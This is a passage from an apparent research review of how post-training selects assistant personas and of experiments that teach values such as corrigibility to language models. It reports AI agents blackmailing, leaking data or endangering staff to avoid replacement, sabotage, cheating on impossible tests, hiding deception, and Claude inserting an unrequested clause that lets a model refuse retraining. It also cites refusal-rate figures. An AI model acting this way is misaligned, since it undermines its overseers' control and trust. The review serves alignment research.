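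Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, used this kind of comparison to detect hidden harmful intent. Amram instructed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct to want to harm the user but act helpfully, and removed answers that seemed suspicious. Amram then used the Olmo base model to calculate how probable the remaining answers were after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and after a neutral description. With 30 answers at a time, the difference ranked the secretly harmful source above the ordinary one 94% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and asking GPT-4.1 to identify the source gave 48%.

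This prediction could have failed, because a base model might not have associated a description of a character with such faint traces of it. But part of the result may have a simpler cause. A description that mentioned only an unspecified hidden intention worked just as well, and it also picked out a model told to love owls, so it seems to have mostly detected the presence of some special instruction. The better test is between two secret intentions, harming the user and becoming the user's closest friend, which the base model told apart 88% of the time. Amram gave the models these intentions in a prompt, so the experiment is better evidence about how models respond to instructions than about what post-training selects.

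Marks and colleagues' advice to developers contains a prediction that would test post-training directly. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt confidential. According to the theory, training the model to deny having one should make it more willing to lie about other things, while training it to say that it can't share the prompt should not. They also recommend adding examples of admirable AI to the training data, which Tice and colleagues' results support.

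### Goals that belong to no persona

Personas may not explain all of an assistant's behaviour, even if they explain much of it. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about where an assistant's goals could come from. At one extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while this serves them. This view likens the network to a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing the Assistant as a friendly mask. If this view is right, studying the Assistant would reveal little about what the system might do in an unfamiliar situation.

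In the view at the other extreme, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and the Assistant is a person inside it. The network has no goals, just as the laws of physics have none, so any goals belong to the simulated characters. If this is right, aligning an assistant means giving one character good intentions.

The evidence doesn't neatly fit either extreme, a shoggoth with its own aims or a neutral simulator. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file, as a base model might. This counts against the shoggoth view, because a shoggoth would presumably show some sign of its aims outside conversations. But in the coin-flip test, the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing, which wouldn't happen in a neutral simulator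 without some leakage between characters.

Large-scale reinforcement learning could move models towards the shoggoth, with goals that don't come from a persona. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples, so their goal-directed behaviour can't have come from a persona. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect otherwise for assistants. Post-training may teach relatively little that is new, and adapting an existing character is an easier way to fit the data than building a new source of goals. They compare this adaptation to evolution, which has turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and arms.

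They expect the first reason to weaken as developers spend more on post-training, and are less sure about the second. Their informal impression is that the theory didn't become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they acknowledge that this may not hold in future. One commenter expected reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant gradually until it no longer resembled any character in the pretraining text. An author replied that power-seeking could come from either a persona or a shoggoth, and that the two are hard to tell apart with current evidence.

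Between the two extremes, post-training might create a simple mechanism that selects which persona responds. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case the system deceives the user although neither character is dishonest, so a test for signs of a lying persona could miss the deception.

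## Experiments in teaching values a base model lacks

A developer may want an assistant to hold a value that its base model rarely or never expresses. How hard the value is to teach depends on what the base model lacks. The model may already show the behaviour, but rarely. It may be able to write a character who holds the value, but not give that value to the assistant. Or it may lack the concept altogether.

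### What training can do about each gap

Rare behaviour is the easiest case for the exponential tilt. If raters recognise the behaviour, the tilt can turn something a model does once in 1,000 responses into its usual response.

Suppose a base model can write convincingly as a Stoic philosopher, but the assistant it simulates shows no Stoicism. Stoic answers to the training prompts are another rare behaviour that the tilt can make common. The tilt doesn't predict how the assistant will answer other prompts. Whether the assistant becomes Stoic in general depends on how the network generalises, which the persona selection model is meant to explain.

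Rewards are least useful when the base model lacks the concept. The responses that would express it might have a total probability of one in a trillion. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, even the exact optimum would raise this only to about one in 45 million. Actual reinforcement learning would do worse, because it can reward only the responses it samples. A run that drew 10 million responses would have about a one-in-100,000 chance of sampling even one that expressed the concept. Reinforcement learning is more likely to work if the value combines familiar parts and training rewards partial versions of it.

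Imitation avoids this bottleneck. Suppose a response has probability p and earns a reward of 1, while all others earn 0. As the response's logit rises, the expected reward increases at a rate of p(1 − p), while the response's log-probability, which SFT maximises, increases at a rate of 1 − p. The gradient from imitation is therefore 1/p times as large, which is a factor of 1,000 for a one-in-1,000 response and a trillion for a one-in-a-trillion response.

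Midtraining on documents uses the same next-token objective, so it has the same advantage. Both methods change the distribution that later training starts from. If the developer then uses the changed model as the reference, the KL penalty helps preserve the new value. However, a network may learn to repeat the text without learning the value behind it, so most experiments test models in situations far from their training data.

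### Model spec midtraining

Demonstrations often fit several values equally well. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to control which one a model learns. Before fine-tuning, they midtrained models on synthetic documents discussing a model spec, a written account of how a model should behave and why.

In a toy experiment, researchers wrote two specs that gave different explanations for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. In one, the preferences came from a liking for affordable and accessible things, and in the other, from a liking for things associated with American culture. The researchers midtrained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant stated those preferences.

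The copy with the affordability spec preferred cheaper options in subjects such as art, transport and fashion. The copy with the American spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents and general instruction data, but not on the cheese conversations, showed these values less strongly. The results held across four training runs with different random seeds.

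The persona account gives a simple explanation. Suppose a base model has three possible assistants and is fine-tuned on ten cheese preferences. The first two columns of weights below are for a model given no documents, and the last two are for one given documents that raised the affordability assistant's starting weight to 10%.

| Assistant | Chance of stating each preference | Starting weight | After ten examples | Starting weight with documents | After ten examples |
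|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values affordability | 90% | 1% | 44% | 10% | 89% |
| Values American things | 90% | 1% | 44% | 1% | 9% |
| Values neither | 50% | 98% | 12% | 89% | 2% |

The conversations rule out the assistant with neither value, but no number of them can distinguish between the other two assistants. The documents can distinguish between them, but have only a modest effect on their own. In this example, the base model has already learned about both values, and training only determines which one the assistant has. The same is surely true of Llama, since people write a lot about low prices and about America.

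The more serious test concerned agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent takes harmful actions to preserve itself or its goals. The model works as a company's e-mail agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. For this test, Li and colleagues wrote a spec explaining how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the ends justify the means. The spec also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data were single exchanges with a user, without tools.

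Training on documents and then fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. The comparison method, fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning about the spec, cut the rates only to 48% and 14%. The documents made a much larger difference for Qwen2.5-32B than for Qwen3-32B, for which the comparison method already worked fairly well.

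The researchers also varied the amount of fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Models trained on the documents did better at every amount of fine-tuning data. Without the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as much fine-tuning data to match them. Qwen3 needed about 60 times as much without written reasoning and 10 times as much with it. These ratios don't include the resources needed to produce the documents and train on them.

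With enough fine-tuning on written reasoning, Qwen3 trained without the documents did as well as Qwen3 trained with them. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the method may lose its advantage when developers do a lot of post-training for reasoning. But harmful actions had almost disappeared with either method, so the test could not have detected a difference, and there was only one training run at each size.

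They also compared three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third, about as long as the second, added detailed subrules. Both longer specs reduced harmful actions, but explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

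### Demonstrating reasons as well as actions

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of explanations while investigating why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of these models' safety training was ordinary chat without tools. The researchers think this training did not prepare the models for situations where they use tools, so in those situations the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AI characters in dramatic stories.

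Their best evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, as if some of the safety training applied only to the Claude character. They also found that training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour. This is weaker evidence about the cause, because such stories might reduce misbehaviour whatever its cause.

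The researchers measured progress by averaging the rates of misbehaviour in scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Sonnet 4 started at 22%. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new transcripts with added instructions about ethics and transparency, and removed the instructions before training. In the new transcripts, the assistant acted just as well as before but also discussed why the alternative would be wrong. Training on these lowered misbehaviour to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

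If an assistant doesn't blackmail someone, the reason could be that blackmail is wrong, that it is risky, or that the assistant never thought of it. A transcript that shows only the action is consistent with all three explanations. Including the assistant's reasons rules out most of them, which is probably why transcripts with reasons teach a model more.

A dataset of advice with 3 million tokens worked as well as the larger set of temptations, which had 85 million. In the advice conversations, the user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant explained what to do. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have.

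The advice data also improved scores on a broader test of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like those in the narrower test did less to improve general behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of this material was about blackmail. Documents taught the facts of the constitution better than conversations did. But after this training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, so they had learned the values without fully attaching them to the assistant. Even Opus 4.5 showed this gap.

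This gap bears on when developers should introduce such documents. A base model has no settled identity, so the simplest thing for it to learn from a document about Claude may be that the assistant has the traits described. A model that can already identify itself as an assistant in training could instead learn which traits its developers want it to display. In the replacement test, the documents helped even though the Qwen models had already been instruction-tuned, so developers don't have to introduce them early to change behaviour.

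Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team tried the same combination on Gemini 3 Flash. The team midtrained the model on invented forum threads, e-mails and research papers describing a Gemini with certain traits, then fine-tuned it on single exchanges in which the assistant showed those traits. The tests put the model in quite different situations: a therapy session in which a client's delusions escalate, work as an agent under pressure to break rules, a threat of replacement, and five turns with an automated auditor that tries to provoke a violation.

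Fine-tuning improved results on all four tests, though sometimes only mildly. Midtraining helped on most of them and often added to the effect of fine-tuning. However, the team spent many weeks getting midtraining to work and saw severe losses of ability along the way. Early midtrained models could list the desired traits when asked about important values but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

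Fine-tuning could also teach the wrong lesson. The team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was vague, and wrote examples of it doing so. The model then asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" Each example was sensible, but the dataset contained too few cases where clarification was unnecessary, so always asking was consistent with the data.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

Reinforcement learning can also extend a value to many situations if the model already shows it often enough to be rewarded. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI generated conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 subject areas. They replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and rewarded responses for showing the traits.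 They trained a second model for the same amount on the standard mixture alone.

On new questions about seven of the traits, the average score was 0.61 with the trait data and 0.41 without it. The trait-trained model also scored higher on 44 of 53 separately built tests of safety, honesty and usefulness in health, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

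Another version used only health conversations for the 5%. It improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, it scored 0.40 for not cheating on impossible programming tasks, compared with 0.14 for the standard model. The gains disappeared when the researchers kept the mixed conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, so the subject matter alone could not have produced them.

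Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the standard model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions that both models answered, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests.

The traits also seemed harder to dislodge. A prompt that told the models to play a harmful medical adviser lowered the standard model's average score on health questions by 0.25 and the trait-trained model's by 0.12. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the trait-trained model kept much more of its general alignment than a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison can't separate the effect of the trait rewards from the effect of reinforcement learning in general.

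The model scored 0.41 without trait data, so it was already giving responses worth reinforcing. The experiment is strong evidence that rewards can make a model express an existing value more often and extend it to new subjects. It doesn't test whether rewards can introduce a value that never appears in the samples.

### Predicting what else a value brings with it

If training on one value changes others, a developer would like to know beforehand which ones. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Claude's constitution and fine-tuned four base models (7 to 32 billion parameters) on one value at a time. They used SFT on synthetic answers for all 66 values, and DPO for 49 of them, with 4,000 preference pairs per value. They then tested every fine-tuned model in 11,188 scenarios where two values conflicted.

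Their measure is the share of the possible change that training achieved. If training moves a model's score for a value from a to a′, the measure is (a′ − a)/(1 − a) for an increase and (a′ − a)/a for a decrease. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 counts as 0.5, and a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 counts as −0.5.

The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted how much training on one changed the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best method reached 0.45 using activations from the model before value training. For each value, it calculated the average difference in activations between answers that supported the value and answers that opposed it, then compared these differences across the two values. A measure like this, which gives the same score in both directions, could have reached at most about 0.89, because training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness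 affects honesty.

A correlation of 0.45 is useful but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The same measure also helped predict how reliably a model trained on several values would recover after a violation. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a message that violated a value into the conversation and checked whether the model went back to following it. Models trained on sets of values with more similar activations tended to recover more often (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions had no significant relation to recovery.

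These results support the idea that a network groups values by the behaviour it associates with them. Adding a value to a spec may therefore have side effects that the value's wording doesn't suggest.

### Gains that fade or stay narrow

The most direct contrary evidence about training on documents comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which repeats part of Tice and colleagues' experiment on a model similar to the company's o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which AIs behaved well, another on a similar amount in which they behaved badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning for reasoning, with no safety training.

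On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about good behaviour and the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The exception was the blackmail scenario, where the copy trained on the good documents did better. On tasks with tools, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

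One possible reason is that the copies had no later training to apply what the documents taught. Li and colleagues found that documents alone achieved much less than documents combined with matching fine-tuning, and Minder and colleagues had similar results with values introduced in pretraining. Tice and colleagues' documents also differed from Anthropic's. They mostly described what fictional AIs did in particular situations, while Anthropic's described the character of the model being trained on them. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of document in the same training run.

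A value taught in midtraining can fade quickly during later, unrelated training. In one experiment, researchers midtrained a model on 3,000 documents to teach it compassion for animals, then tested it on 26 questions covering 13 ethical dimensions. It scored 77%, compared with 40% for models taught through instruction tuning. The effect extended to compassion for people, and the model did no worse on standard tests of safety or ability. However, its advantage disappeared after further instruction tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

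Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. But they chose training environments aimed at harmlessness, which rewarded much the same behaviour as the documents encouraged. Together, the two results suggest that a newly taught value needs some support in later training. Occasional examples in general instruction data that draw on the value may be enough, but nobody seems to have measured how much support is needed.

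Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic, gives a broader negative assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions cyber exploits that Claude and other systems directed at real people, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey is arguing for the team's own kind of research, but the team also investigates such incidents and sees many of the training's results.

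The two accounts disagree less than they appear to. Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants of their data and reported which generalised best, without claiming to have solved the problem. Several variants generalised poorly, including the obvious one of demonstrating the right action. A method that cuts the average misbehaviour rate in three scenarios from 22% to 1% can still leave many other situations in which the model misbehaves.

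### Values that human writing already contains

Nearly every value in these experiments already appears in human writing. People have written at length about thrift, patriotism, honesty, fairness and kindness to animals. The experiments therefore mostly show how to make a familiar value more common or attach it to the assistant. They show little about how to teach a concept the base model lacks.

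Some of the designs even exclude concepts that a base model lacks. Liu and colleagues left 17 of their 66 values out of the DPO experiment because public preference data contained too few examples of them. Their best predictor also requires answers that support and oppose each value. They had the base model write these answers, which a model that lacked the concept couldn't do.

The closest example of a new value is the charter for trading voyages that Baines and colleagues invented. Models learned to follow it even when doing so reduced their profit. No pretraining text would have contained the charter, but ordinary ideas about rules and duties were enough to understand it, so it was a new combination of old concepts.

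Perhaps anything documents can teach has to be like this, because a document can explain a value only in words the model already understands. Having a concept would then be a matter of degree, like support. To find out how much the degree matters, researchers could remove one value and closely related ones from a small model's pretraining data, much as Tice and colleagues removed discussion of AI. They could then try to teach the model that value with documents, demonstrations and rewards, and compare the results with those for a model pretrained on the unfiltered data.

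### Accepting correction or replacement

The hardest candidate is corrigibility, here meaning an agent's willing acceptance of correction, retraining or replacement. Developers want it because they may discover only after training that an agent's values are wrong. It is much less clear that human text contains this kind of acceptance than that it contains honesty or kindness.

People rarely face a choice like whether to accept retraining. An employee who accepts dismissal keeps the same values, whereas an agent that accepts retraining lets other people change its values. Stories about people usually treat that kind of change as brainwashing, and stories about AI often have the machine fight its shutdown.

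Removing those stories might not be enough, because a model can also arrive at resistance through ordinary reasoning about means and ends. In a sample that Kutasov and colleagues printed, a model assigned the goal of serving American interests reasoned that being decommissioned would stop it from doing so, and chose blackmail. A model could learn that pattern from any text about people pursuing goals. Tice and colleagues' model trained without documents about AI still chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, though confusion about the test format may explain part of that.

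People have written a great deal about stepping aside. Officials leave office after losing elections, trustees put other people's interests first, and some religious traditions teach detachment from the self, an idea Li and colleagues used in their spec. In an example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model trained on advice about other people's dilemmas accepted its decommissioning, on the grounds that the company's leaders had decided through a proper process and were entitled to change their priorities. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* likewise uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because the company expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default.

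These precedents supply much of the value, but the acceptance they show is conditional. Officials accept defeat in a fair election but may resist a coup. The model in the example noted that the chief executive had approved its replacement. An agent with this value might cooperate with a change it considers legitimate and oppose one it considers wrong. Many people would admire that in a person, but it is a poor safeguard if the agent's judgement is what needs correcting. Human writing contains far fewer examples of acceptance that holds even when the agent disagrees.

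An anecdote from December 2026 illustrates how easily an exception to corrigibility can enter training documents. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to write documents meant to teach a model strong corrigibility, even in extreme cases. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents were used, though the same technique worked for other counterintuitive beliefs. Lundqvist later found that Claude had added an unrequested clause allowing a model to decline to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. Because of this clause, the result doesn't show that documents can't teach corrigibility.

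Before any alignment midtraining, the two Qwen models avoided harmful actions in 32% and 46% of the replacement tests, often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen the behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that corrigibility was still a relative weakness of recent commercial models, but their trait training improved it along with the other six traits they tested.

However, these tests mostly measure whether an agent refrains from harmful resistance. An agent that wanted to survive but saw no good way to do so would also pass the replacement test. A more informative test would give an agent evidence of a flaw in its own values that nobody else has noticed, and check whether it reports the flaw when doing so will lead to its retraining.
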